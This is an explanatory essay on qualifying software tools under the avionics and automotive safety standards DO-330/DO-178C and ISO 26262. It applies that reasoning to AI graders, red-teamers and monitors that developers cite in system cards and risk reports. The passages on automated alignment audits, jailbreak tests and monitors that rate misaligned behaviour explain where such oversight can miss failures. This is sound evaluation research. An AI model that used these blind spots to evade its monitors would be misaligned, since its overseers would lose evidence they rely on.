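# Software tool qualification under DO-330 and ISO 26262, applied to AI evaluators

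## Software tools in safety standards, and what AI evaluators do

In software tool qualification, the maker of a safety-critical product shows that a program its engineers use to build or test the product can be relied on without a separate check of its output. The avionics rules are mainly in DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The automotive rules are part of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The people who wrote these rules had compilers, code generators and test programs in mind. Since then, AI developers have started to use AI systems to test, attack and grade other AI systems, and they cite the results when they argue that a new model is safe enough to release. It is not obvious whether an AI system used this way is a tool under these standards, or what its user would have to show if it were.

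### How a tool becomes part of the safety argument

DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (RTCA, 2011), defines a tool as a computer program, or a functional part of one, that people use to help develop, transform, test, analyse, produce or modify another program, its data or its documentation. RTCA says that industries outside aviation, including cars and space, may also use the document. According to *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide from the compiler maker AdaCore, each industry sets its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 then supplies the objectives.

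A compiler is the clearest example of the problem. Engineers write source code, colleagues review it, and the compiler turns it into the machine instructions that run in the aircraft. A compiler bug can put a wrong instruction into a program whose source code is correct, and the reviewers cannot catch the error because they read only the source.

A faulty test tool can leave errors in the software undetected, but it doesn't add any. For example, a coverage analyser reports which parts of the code the tests have exercised. If it reports that the tests reached every branch when one branch never ran, the engineers may stop writing tests, and any error in that branch stays in the flight software. Because harm requires both a fault in the product and a miss by the tool, the avionics rules are generally stricter with code generators than with test tools.

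Once nobody checks a tool's output, the tool becomes part of the argument that the product is safe. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a test-tool vendor, quotes DO-178C, the main avionics software standard, on the purpose of qualification, which is to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates. So the tool is judged against the work it replaces and need not be perfect. Qualification is also unnecessary if someone checks the output. Rapita Systems, another vendor, tells its customers that a commercial tool that automates DO-178C verification needs qualification if they do not plan to review its output by hand.

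### Verification, credit and severity

In verification, engineers use review, analysis and testing to check that each product of development (requirements, design, code) meets what the previous step specified for it. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's author does the checking, and DO-178C lets a tool take that person's place. This is sensible for repetitive work, such as comparing a million outputs with their expected values, where a person's attention is likely to lapse, but it means that a tool can be the only independent check.

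DO-178C consists largely of objectives, and the applicant must show the certification authority how they met each one. An applicant who uses a tool's report as evidence for an objective is claiming certification credit for the tool. The credit applies to one objective in one aircraft system, so credit for a test tool on last year's autopilot does not carry over to this year's.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a top claim, splits that into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. ISO 26262 requires one, and some AI developers now write similar documents.

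Authorities want more evidence when a failure would be worse. In avionics, the design assurance level (DAL) runs from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where it would not affect safety. DO-178C has more objectives for the higher levels, and EASA, the European regulator, tells applicants in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Car makers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the strictest. They derive it from how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could control it. Sudden loss of steering at motorway speed would rate near the top. Both industries also grade tools, with five tool qualification levels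 (TQLs) in DO-330 and three tool confidence levels (TCLs) in ISO 26262.

AI developers have no shared equivalent of the DAL, which grades software by what happens to the people on board if it fails. Developers' own grades, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", rate a model's dangerous capabilities. Nobody has settled on a scale for the consequences of failure in a general-purpose chatbot, which may write poems for one user and run payroll for another.

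### Graders, test generators and red-teamers

An AI evaluator is an AI system whose output is evidence about another AI system. The most common type is the grader, also called an LLM judge. It reads a model's answer or a whole transcript, usually along with a written policy or scoring guide, and outputs a label (such as "harmful" or "acceptable") or a score. A faulty grader misses answers it should have flagged or flags acceptable ones.

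An AI test generator writes the prompts or scenarios on which a developer runs the model, but it does not judge the results. If it never writes the kind of prompt that would expose a problem, the problem stays hidden even when every later step works properly. Some products both generate the tests and score the answers. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a platform from the company Aymara that turns a safety policy written in ordinary language into adversarial prompts and then scores the answers with an AI rater. Contreras reports that the company validated the rater against human judgments, which is a first step towards the sort of evidence that a qualification authority would want.

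An AI red-teamer searches for inputs that make another model behave badly. Unlike a test generator, it can read the model's answer, change its approach and try again. It outputs a collection of successful attacks and a success rate, which depends on how good the attacker is. OpenAI reports some results of this kind as a function of the attacker's budget. For a budget of n attempts, the model counts as having resisted the attacks only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all n. Even with a large budget, a weak attacker can make the model look safer than it is.

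### What developers accept, and what people read

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a technical report on the model's testing and safety, describes the use of all of these. In the automated behavioural audit, an investigator model probes the new model in a simulated scenario, playing the user and making up tool results. It can rewind and start again. Anthropic ran about 3,200 such sessions per model, starting from about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. A separate judge model, Claude Mythos 5, then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, from fraud to sycophancy, producing more than 100,000 scores per model. Anthropic's description of the audit does not give the number of scores that a person checked.

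The card gives more detail on its review of training data. Claude Opus 4.8 summarised roughly one and a half million training episodes. Staff went through summaries and underlying transcripts, various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a human examined the noteworthy claims directly. This is a reasonable way to divide scarce attention, but a human who examines what the models found noteworthy will catch only false alarms, not problems the models missed. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 flagged two main shortfalls, including that the draft left out how the model behaves when it directs other AI agents, and Anthropic revised the text.

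OpenAI relies on AI evaluators about as heavily. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts for a fixed set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety training. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training the model.

To estimate how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new ending. One language model simulated the responses of the tools Astra called. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones and picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. An AI monitor then rated every ending for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. It rated 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity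 3 or above, compared with 73 for the older model.

So the figure of 34 depends on a simulator, a model used to validate the simulator, and a monitor. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) has already answered an industry question about avionics tools that work on other tools. It said that if a tool falls in the four strictest of DO-330's five levels, the programs used to develop or verify it also need qualification, unless someone verifies their output.

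People at OpenAI read some of this. The card describes four of the severity-3 cases in enough detail that somebody must have gone through them, and OpenAI says that level 4 has only ever appeared as a false positive or in synthetic tests, which it could not know without looking. In its account of the simulation, OpenAI does not say how many of the flagged tasks people reviewed, or how many of the more than 54,000 tasks that fell below severity 3, where a missed failure would be.

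Evaluation software can also produce wrong results because of ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health benchmarks because someone had misconfigured the evaluation.

The results do feed into safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is built from numbered claims, much like a safety case. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that show up across many situations and that nobody has noticed) is very unlikely. Claim 3.4, one of the four claims supporting it, rests on the company's alignment assessment, and in Anthropic's system cards the automated audit is a large part of that assessment. A judge model that systematically missed something in the audit would therefore weaken claim 3.4, and through it claim 3.

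Developers acknowledge that these scores have limits. Anthropic writes that the audit's absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are mainly good for comparing models. OpenAI writes that a zero failure rate in one of its tests does not establish that the model will respect every limit in real use. Both companies' system cards include tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low and attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the audit is not the only basis for that estimate. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI and Google both combine automated tests with expert review or human red-teaming, although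 much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra already have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

### Ten thousand conversations

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model for general use. Its engineers run 10,000 conversations with the model, and a grader checks every transcript against the company's policy on harmful content. The grader flags 80 of them, or 0.8%. The developer's safety case then cites this run as evidence that the model's failure rate is below 1%.

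Sampling error alone does not undermine the claim, though it comes close. The 95% confidence interval for 80 in 10,000 is about 0.64% to 0.99%. This calculation assumes that all 10,000 labels are correct. It also assumes that the conversations are typical of real use, which is a separate concern.

If 20 of the 9,920 conversations that the grader passed were in fact harmful, the true count would be 100, the rate would be 1%, and the claim would be false. That is about one wrong pass in 500. Any harmless conversations among the 80 flags would instead make the true rate lower than the reported one. Which effect is larger depends on the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of acceptable outputs it passes). The figure of 80 gives no information about either.

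Having people read every transcript would take about 830 hours at five minutes each, or five months of full-time work for one person, and the developer would have to repeat the work for the next version of the model. The developer uses a grader to avoid this. In DO-178C terms, the grader automates a verification process, and the claim of "below 1%" is the credit the developer wants for it.

The grader resembles the coverage analyser more than the compiler, because in this use it can hide a model's failures but cannot make the model worse. A broken test tool does harm only if the software has a fault and the tool misses it. Flight software may well have no fault for the tool to miss, but everyone accepts that a language model has some failures, and the dispute is about how many. The claim therefore depends on how many failures the grader missed.

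Neither DO-330 nor ISO 26262 binds the maker of a chatbot, but the reasoning behind them may also apply outside aircraft and cars. The developer in this example accepts a program's output as safety evidence without an independent check, which is the practice both standards exist to control. Does the grader have to be qualified before the claim can be accepted?

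## Avionics: when a tool must be qualified, and what that takes

If the grader in that example were checking flight software, section 12.2 of DO-178C would determine whether it had to be qualified. An applicant (the company seeking approval for an aircraft system) must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and if nobody verifies the tool's output. If either condition isn't met, the applicant can use the tool without qualifying it.

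The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), known as AC 20-115D, presents DO-178C, which is not itself a regulation, as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to show the agency that software meets the airworthiness rules. An applicant who chooses this route must follow all applicable parts of the circular. For tools, the circular accepts section 12.2 of DO-178C together with DO-330 as a method. Section 12.2 sets out when a tool needs qualification and how strictly, and DO-330 lists the objectives that the applicant must then meet.

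### The trigger

Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, explained the rule to researchers who write formal-methods tools, which prove mathematically that a program has some property. He asked whether the applicant uses the tool to satisfy a certification objective, whether the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a certification process, and whether anyone verifies its output. A bug finder doesn't need to be qualified if an engineer runs it out of curiosity and colleagues still carry out every required review.

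A tool automates a process when it does the job a person used to do, and reduces it when the person still does part of the job. Engineers eliminate a process when they skip it because of the tool's output.

Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that verifying a tool's output means satisfying all the DO-178C objectives that apply to that output, through some mix of reviews, analyses and other tools. This is feasible for a code generator, because colleagues can review the generated source code as if a programmer had written it. It is much harder for a tool that looks for errors, because its report lists only the errors it found, and finding the ones it missed means reviewing the code by hand. In practice, users of such tools either qualify them or save little work.

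Pothon adds that a company that reviews the output of an unqualified code generator can claim credit for only some of the source code objectives and must still do all of its testing. A company that qualifies the generator may also be able to claim credit for part of the testing.

Avionics teams often test software on a simulator, a program that imitates the flight computer. Whether the simulator must be qualified depends on the credit the applicant wants from those tests. One DO-178C objective is that the finished software is compatible with the real flight computer. According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), a team needs to qualify its simulator only if it counts simulator tests towards that objective. The team can qualify it by running a representative set of tests on both the simulator and the real computer and comparing the results. It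 may then use the simulator alone, but only for tests where the two are equivalent at detecting errors.

Under DO-178C, a tool that needs qualification must provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. Pothon reports that the committee behind the standard thought automated tools could be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis and wanted to encourage their use.

### Three criteria

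Section 12.2 sorts tools by the harm their errors could do and how much credit the applicant wants to claim for using the tool.

A tool meets criterion 1 if its output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. The standard example is an autocode generator, which turns a design model, such as a diagram of control logic, into source code. Pothon calls autocode generators, along with similar tools that generate configuration files, the principal and perhaps only examples. A compiler also fits the wording, but engineers test the compiled program, which verifies the compiler's output.

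A tool meets criterion 3 if it could fail to detect an error and criterion 2 does not apply. A coding-rule checker, which searches source code for violations of the project's coding standard, is a typical case. The applicant uses it to claim credit for a single objective, that the source code conforms to standards.

Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification, and so could fail to detect an error, when the applicant uses its output to justify cutting either verification that the tool does not perform or a development process that could affect the airborne software. For example, suppose a static analyser, which examines code without running it, reports that a program can never divide by zero. If the applicant claims only that the source code has passed a review for this error, the analyser is a criterion 3 tool. If the applicant also uses the report to justify dropping the tests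 for division by zero, the same analyser becomes a criterion 2 tool. Rapita Systems gives another example, in which engineers test the design model and then do less checking of the code generated from it.

The extra criterion exists because DO-178C requires several verification steps in a row, which Pothon compares to filters, so that a later step may catch an error that an earlier one missed. In the division example, the tests run the compiled program and could expose a compiler fault that source code analysis would miss. If an applicant drops those tests because of the analyser's report, the analyser has to be thorough enough that the tests would have caught nothing more.

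The distinction makes sense because the authority is judging a use of the tool. The analyser's report may be excellent evidence about division by zero and weak evidence about whatever else the tests would have found. Even specialists find the distinction odd, though. Cofer's slide on criterion 2 quotes an official-sounding rationale about credit for activities "that are not the direct purpose of that verification activity", with the comment "WTF?".

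The criterion and the software's design assurance level together give the tool qualification level:

| | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: output is part of the airborne software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could fail to detect an error, and its output justifies cutting another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
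| Criterion 3: could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DAL E has no column because a failure of such software would not affect safety. Surprisingly, the bottom row requires the same TQL-5 for a coding-rule checker whether it checks software that could bring down the aircraft or software whose failure would only inconvenience the crew. Presumably the committee accepted this because the other filters stay in place, and there are more of them at DAL A.

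An applicant who cannot meet TQL-4 for a criterion 2 tool can instead qualify it at TQL-5, claim credit only for what the tool checked, and keep the other process. The applicant might later use the tool's service history (its record in past use) to argue for the wider credit. DO-330 also has an appendix item on lowering a tool's level when the credit is minor or other activities would probably catch the same errors. Pothon says the equivalent note in DO-178B, the previous edition of the avionics standard, was difficult to apply, and he is not sure the new text will work better.

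DO-178B had only two categories, development tools and verification tools, and verification tools now fall under criterion 2 or 3. The FAA lets a company keep using its DO-178B qualification process for a verification tool that now needs TQL-5. If the tool now needs TQL-4, the company should requalify it under DO-330.

### What the tool's user has to show

DO-330 groups its objectives in tables. The one called Table T-0 covers the user's side, and it has seven objectives:

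1. The applicant establishes whether the tool needs qualification, and at which level. The answer goes into the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the document in which the applicant tells the authority how it intends to comply.
2. The user writes the tool operational requirements, the statement of what the tool must do in this project. They need to cover only the functions that the project relies on.
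3. The user installs the tool in its operational environment, meaning the machines, operating system and settings with which the project will run it.
4. Reviewers confirm that the operational requirements are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent.
5. The user shows that the tool, running in that environment, does what the operational requirements state.
6. Reviewers confirm that the operational requirements are sufficient and correct for the process that the tool will eliminate, reduce or automate.
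7. The user runs the tool in its environment to show that it meets the needs of the software process.

Objectives 4 and 5 cover verification, in which the user checks that the tool's operational requirements are well written and that the tool meets them. Objectives 6 and 7 cover validation, in which the user checks whether a tool built to those requirements would do the job. A tool can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a project uses a tool to compare test results with expected values, and the operational requirements state that it must report any difference greater than 0.01. If the tool does this, it passes verification. But if the autopilot's requirements call for accuracy to 0.001, the tool will accept results that it should have flagged, and only validation can reveal the problem.

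DO-178C leaves the validation of flight software requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft system. A tool has no equivalent engineers, so DO-330 makes the tool's user responsible for validating its requirements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018) explains that, for objective 6, reviewers compare the operational requirements with the process described in the certification plan and check that everything in the process has a corresponding requirement.

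Another query arose because objective 4 includes the word "verifiable" but the detailed instructions behind it do not. A company asked whether it still had to consider the word, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) answers that it did. Objective 5 depends on requirements being verifiable, because nobody can write a test for a requirement such as "the tool shall report unclear code" until someone has defined "unclear".

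A few objectives outside Table T-0 apply even at TQL-5. The user must identify, under configuration control, which version of the tool, its settings and its qualification records the project relied on, and archive them so that others can reconstruct the work. Quality-assurance staff confirm that people followed the approved plans. The user must also analyse the tool's known problems, for instance from the vendor's bug list, and check whether any affects the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this analysis may be difficult without information from the vendor, but the committee kept it because a known bug may reduce the credit the applicant can claim.

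A TQL-5 tool requires less paperwork than tools at the stricter levels. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) states that it does not need its own qualification plan if the certification plan contains the essential information. This includes an overview of the tool and its interfaces, the evidence the applicant will produce, who is responsible for what, and anything unusual that may affect qualification, such as how the applicant will ensure determinism (the same output for the same input).

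Qualification is meant to match the confidence that a human reviewer gave, but none of these objectives requires the applicant to measure how well the replaced process worked, for example by counting the coding-rule violations that reviewers missed. In effect, the applicant shows that the tool checks the same things the reviewers did and works as specified, and the authority infers equal confidence from that.

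### From TQL-5 to TQL-1

Pothon writes that an applicant should be able to qualify a TQL-5 tool without any data from its maker, and that the committee deliberately avoided requiring more than DO-178B did. The user treats the tool as a black box, tests it against written requirements and documents the result.

Cofer told his audience that they greatly overestimated this requirement. DO-333, the avionics supplement on formal methods, requires that the underlying method be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false, and peer-reviewed papers are typical evidence. It does not require a proof that the program implementing the method is correct, though a formal-methods researcher might expect it to. At TQL-5, the expected evidence for the program is a set of test cases. NASA also paid for a simulated qualification, because formal-methods tools had rarely gone through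 the process. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, carried it out on a tool called Kind 2 between 2014 and 2016 and published the documents to help applicants and authorities.

TQL-5 qualification sometimes adds little confidence. Pothon discusses simple programs that compare two files and list the differences. Read literally, section 12.2 requires them to be qualified, since they could miss a difference. He argues that qualifying such a widely used program would not really increase confidence in it, because the tests would probably not find whatever errors remain, and he says that in most cases nobody requires it. TQL-5 seems useful mostly because it makes the user write down what the tool is for and check that it does that on the project's own machines.

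TQL-4 requires work from the tool's maker, who must write a second set of requirements, the tool requirements, describing everything the tool does, including functions this user never uses. The maker must also document the tool's architecture in more detail and verify that the tool meets the tool requirements. If a commercial vendor never produced these records or will not share them, DO-330 has separate provisions for commercial tools that let the applicant fill some of the gaps.

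At TQL-1 the tool goes through much the same process as DAL A flight software, for which Cofer counts 71 objectives. The tool's developer refines the requirements into detailed ones, writes tests from them and measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The tests must also cover external components, such as the routines the tool calls to open files or allocate memory. AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) describes a code generator whose operational requirements define every rule for translating the model into source code.

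Qualifying a code generator earns credit on the source code, so engineers can largely stop reviewing what it generates. They still have to work out the code's worst-case running time separately and check that the generator processed every input file. Cofer told his audience that a qualified compiler or code generator "does not buy you much". Many teams use an unqualified generator and verify its output.

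### Tools for qualifying tools

The maker of a TQL-1 code generator will want to automate some of the work of qualifying it, for example with a program that checks the generator's test results. If nobody verifies that program's output, its errors could go unnoticed, so it may need to be qualified too. DO-330 handles this with a simplified version of section 12.2. A program that could introduce an error into the tool being qualified needs the same level as that tool. A program that could only fail to detect an error in the tool needs TQL-5 and never more, because the simplified version has no counterpart to Criterion 2.

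Without a stopping point, the user would then have to qualify the programs that test the second-layer program, and so on. The regress stops at TQL-5 because only the four stricter levels require the user to assess supporting programs. Pothon defends this by arguing that, at TQL-5, accurate and complete operational requirements and representative tests matter more than the environment in which the user runs the tests.

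For a code generator at TQL-1, a program that compares its test results needs TQL-5 if nobody checks that program's output, and the programs used to test the comparison program need no qualification. This is a practical compromise. For those last programs, the standard relies on people having written sensible requirements and personally reviewed the test results.

### One project, one version

Certification credit for a tool applies to only one aircraft system, so no tool is "DO-330 qualified" in general. Certificates from testing bodies such as TÜV count in other industries but not in avionics, as LDRA tells its customers.

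Much of the evidence can carry over, though. According to Pothon, a project can reuse a previous qualification without further changes if the tool version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the required level is no stricter than before. If only the environment has changed, for example through a workstation upgrade, the user can handle the change without the maker by showing that the maker's test environment still represents the one in use and analysing which operational checks the change affects. If the tool itself has changed, someone has to analyse the impact and repeat the affected verification. Vendors therefore sell qualification kits with ready-made requirements, test cases and expected results, which the user adapts and runs on the project's own installation.

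### Qualifying a coding-rule checker

Suppose a company is writing DAL A flight-control software in C, under a coding standard with 120 rules. Until now, engineers have read every source file to check it against the standard. The company buys an automated checker and wants to stop that manual review.

The checker automates a verification process. The engineers will read the violations it reports but won't look for the ones it misses, so nobody verifies its output and section 12.2 applies. The checker adds nothing to the flight software, and the company claims credit only for conformance to the coding standard. This makes it a criterion 3 tool, which requires qualification at TQL-5. The company records all this in its certification plan.

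Next the company writes the operational requirements. The checker supports 95 of the 120 rules. The other 25, such as a rule that comments must explain the purpose of each function, need a person's judgement, so the company limits its claim to the 95. For each of these, the requirements specify what counts as a violation and what message the checker must give. They also specify what the checker must do with a file it cannot read, since a checker that silently skipped the file would report no violations in it.

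A reviewer sends back one requirement because it mentions "overly complex functions", which nobody could test. The revised requirement sets a numerical limit. The company then installs version 9.2 of the checker on its build machines with the settings that the project will use, and puts the version and settings under configuration control.

To verify the tool, engineers prepare 190 test files, including at least one that breaks each rule and one that obeys it. Some of the files come from the vendor's kit. The engineers write down the expected result for each file before running the checker, which passes all 190 tests. The files that break the rules matter most, because a checker that never reported anything would still pass half of the tests.

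Validation turns up two problems. A reviewer compares the operational requirements with the coding standard line by line and finds that one rule changed after the engineers wrote the requirements, so the checker has been enforcing the old version. Then the team runs the checker on a representative part of the real flight code and compares its report with a careful manual review. The manual review finds several violations that the checker missed because it did not check the code inside macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands into longer code. None of the 190 test files contained a macro.

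The vendor's list of known problems confirms that version 9.2 ignores macros for six of the rules. Rather than wait for a new version, the company has engineers check macros by hand for those six rules and writes this limitation into the operational requirements. It corrects the outdated rule, repeats the tests that the changes affect, and has its quality-assurance staff confirm that everyone followed the plan. It reports the results to the authority in its summary of the software work. If the authority accepts them, the company receives credit for using version 9.2 to check 95 rules on this aircraft system, with an exception for macros.

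A few months later the vendor releases version 9.3, which handles macros properly. The company can stay with 9.2 and go on checking macros by hand, or it can move to 9.3 after analysing what changed and repeating the affected tests. An engineer might also notice that one of the 95 rules forbids a function from calling itself, and propose dropping the tests that look for programs running out of memory as a result. That would make the checker a criterion 2 tool, which needs TQL-4 at DAL A, and the company would have to ask the vendor for requirements and test records that may not exist.

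## Automotive: tool impact, error detection and confidence levels

Under ISO 26262, a car maker that bought the same coding-rule checker would also have to estimate how likely someone is to notice the checker's mistakes. If they are likely enough to be noticed, the company can use the checker without qualifying it.

The ISO 26262 rules for software tools are in clause 11 of part 8, and they have two steps. The company classifies each tool it relies on for safety-related work, then qualifies the ones whose classification requires it. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Compliance with ISO 26262* (Bagnara, 2020) lists what the company has to settle beforehand, including the exact tool, its configuration, what people will use it for, the machines it will run on and the highest ASIL involved. The result holds only for that combination.

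### Impact and detection

The classification starts with tool impact (TI). A company may choose TI1 if it can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither put an error into a safety-related part of the car nor hide one. In all other cases the tool is TI2. The same program can be in either class, depending on how it is used. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, an article from a chip maker, gives the example of a simulator for machine-learning models. The simulator is TI1 if engineers use it for quick checks and then verify everything on the real hardware, but TI2 if they count some of its runs as verification.

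For a TI2 tool, the company then estimates tool error detection (TD), which is its confidence that something in the tool or elsewhere in the development process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases. The two ratings together give the tool confidence level:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
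| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, even if engineers use it on steering software rated ASIL D. The ASIL affects only the second step, where it determines which qualification methods the standard recommends. In avionics, by contrast, a higher design assurance level can raise the tool qualification level.

The name "tool confidence level" has caused a lot of confusion. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* (2022) describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence. An article in Semiconductor Engineering argues that TCL1 is the lowest level, because the user hardly needs to trust the tool itself. The second reading is easier to work with, since it explains why the requirements increase from TCL1 to TCL3. On either reading, TCL describes how a project uses a tool, not the tool's quality. For this reason Siemens, which sells chip-design tools, warns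 customers about vendors who claim to have "achieved" TCL2.

ISO 26262 is also stricter about test tools than the avionics rules, which usually require only TQL-5 for them. A tool that can miss errors is TI2, just like a code generator. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, gives the example of a static analyser that looks for reads past the end of an array. If no other test in the project focuses on that kind of error, the guideline rates the analyser TD3 and therefore TCL3, the same as an unchecked code generator.

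### The same tool in different workflows

ZVEI classifies a code generator according to several ways of using it. If nobody systematically tests the generated code, the generator is TCL3 and the company has to qualify it. The same generator is TCL1 if the company fully verifies the code with tests, reviews and static analysis. It is also TCL1 if the company runs a checker designed for that generator, or generates the code again with a different generator and compares the results. So one car maker may have to qualify a tool that another can use without qualifying it.

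Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues contrast this with DO-178C in *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*. They write that DO-178C's classification does not depend on whether other steps would detect the tool's errors. This is roughly right, although avionics exempts a tool from qualification if someone fully verifies its output. ISO 26262 accepts any measure that gives high confidence of catching the errors, and has a middle grade for measures that would probably catch them.

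A company can therefore spend its money on either checks or qualification, but it has to keep the checks for as long as it relies on them. ZVEI points out that removing a redundant tool from the process may invalidate another tool's TCL. For example, someone who cancels the licence for a second code generator may not realise that the first was TCL1 only because of the second.

The TD estimate is the weak point. Siemens calls it subjective and thinks a vendor would struggle to justify TD1 for its own tool. Guo and ZVEI disagree about code generators. Guo has medium confidence that a malfunction would be caught, because the faulty code would very likely fail to compile, while ZVEI gives an unchecked generator TD3. ZVEI's rating seems safer, since code that calculates the wrong braking force can still compile.

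Companies often rely on unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, to catch compiler errors, but even thorough tests may catch fewer than they appear to. Bagnara gives the example of a short C function that adds up numbers in a loop. One test, with the input 1, runs every line of the source code. But at its highest optimization setting, the compiler also generates machine code that adds several numbers at once when the loop runs longer, and this test never reaches it. According to Bagnara, unit tests that achieve full coverage of the source code, by a strict measure, achieve only 50% to 80% coverage of the machine instructions. The tests won't find a compiler error in the instructions they never run. Bagnara's company, BUGSENG, sells tools and so benefits from stricter qualification, but the example is easy to verify.

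Machine learning makes tool errors harder to detect. Guo says it is almost impossible to tell, by examining a traffic-light classifier or watching it work in an application, whether the training program has produced a correct model, and so recommends TD3. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) similarly warns that several training frameworks and machine-learning simulation and test tools may end up at TCL2 or TCL3, and that their complexity could make them difficult to qualify.

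Guo suggests a way to avoid qualification. Suppose a team trains a model on 500 images and tests it on another 500. The test may not reveal that the training program malfunctioned, so the program is TI2 and TD3. With many more images, Guo says, the team could claim TD1. This would help if the extra test images included the situations in which the model fails, but a hundred thousand pictures of sunny motorways would not show that it misreads lane markings in snow.

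### How to list a tool's possible errors

A company can't estimate whether it would detect a tool's errors without some idea of what they might be. Bug lists contain only the errors that people have already found, so Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, work with potential errors, which describe in general terms what could go wrong. For example, "file content corrupted" is a potential error in a file-compression program, and a concrete instance would be "Version 7.3 corrupts files larger than 4 GB at the highest compression setting".

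An analyst can look for potential errors in two ways. In the function-based method, the analyst splits the tool into its functions and considers how each could fail. A compression program, for example, has to go through a list of files, load them, transform them and write the result. In the artifact-based method, the analyst examines only the tool's output, combining each part of it with guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong", a technique borrowed from the hazard studies known as HAZOP. For an archive, "too few" could mean that a file is missing.

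The paper reports that the function-based method took significantly more work. It produced many versions of the same problem, such as content corrupted during reading or during writing, which the same check would catch. But if the tool needs qualification, knowing how its functions can fail helps the company decide what to test.

The analyst then looks for a measure against each potential error. The measure can be a check, which detects the error after it happens, or a restriction, which prevents it, for example by forbidding some of the tool's features. To detect corrupted content in an archive, engineers can unpack it and compare the files with the originals. That comparison may miss a changed file date or permission, so they also compare the two directory listings. A check can catch a tool's errors only if the tool's output reaches it, and the analysis software rejects models in which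 it doesn't.

Slotosch and colleagues describe a more complicated example, in which a test program runs the product code on a test board and compares the results with the expected values. If the compiler has introduced an error into the product code, this comparison will very likely reveal it. But the same compiler also compiles the test program, and an error there may cause the test to pass a faulty product. So the company could rate the compiler TD1 for errors in the product code but not for errors in the test code, and the worst rating determines the level for the whole tool. The company can fix this by repeating the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and coverage tool.

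A second tool is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Slotosch and colleagues warn about common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats two safeguards that people assumed were separate. For example, two compilers from different vendors may contain the same commercial parser, the part that reads the source code.

### Thirty-seven tools

Slotosch and colleagues applied this method to a company's chain of 37 tools for developing automotive software that works closely with the hardware. They identified 136 use cases, from writing requirements to maintenance.

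They first modelled the tools, their use cases and the files passed between them, then added potential errors and possible measures against them. The developers who used the tools reviewed the list and rejected, confirmed or added entries. Of these measures, the next version included only the checks and restrictions that the company already had in place. On that basis, 11 of the 37 tools were TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification.

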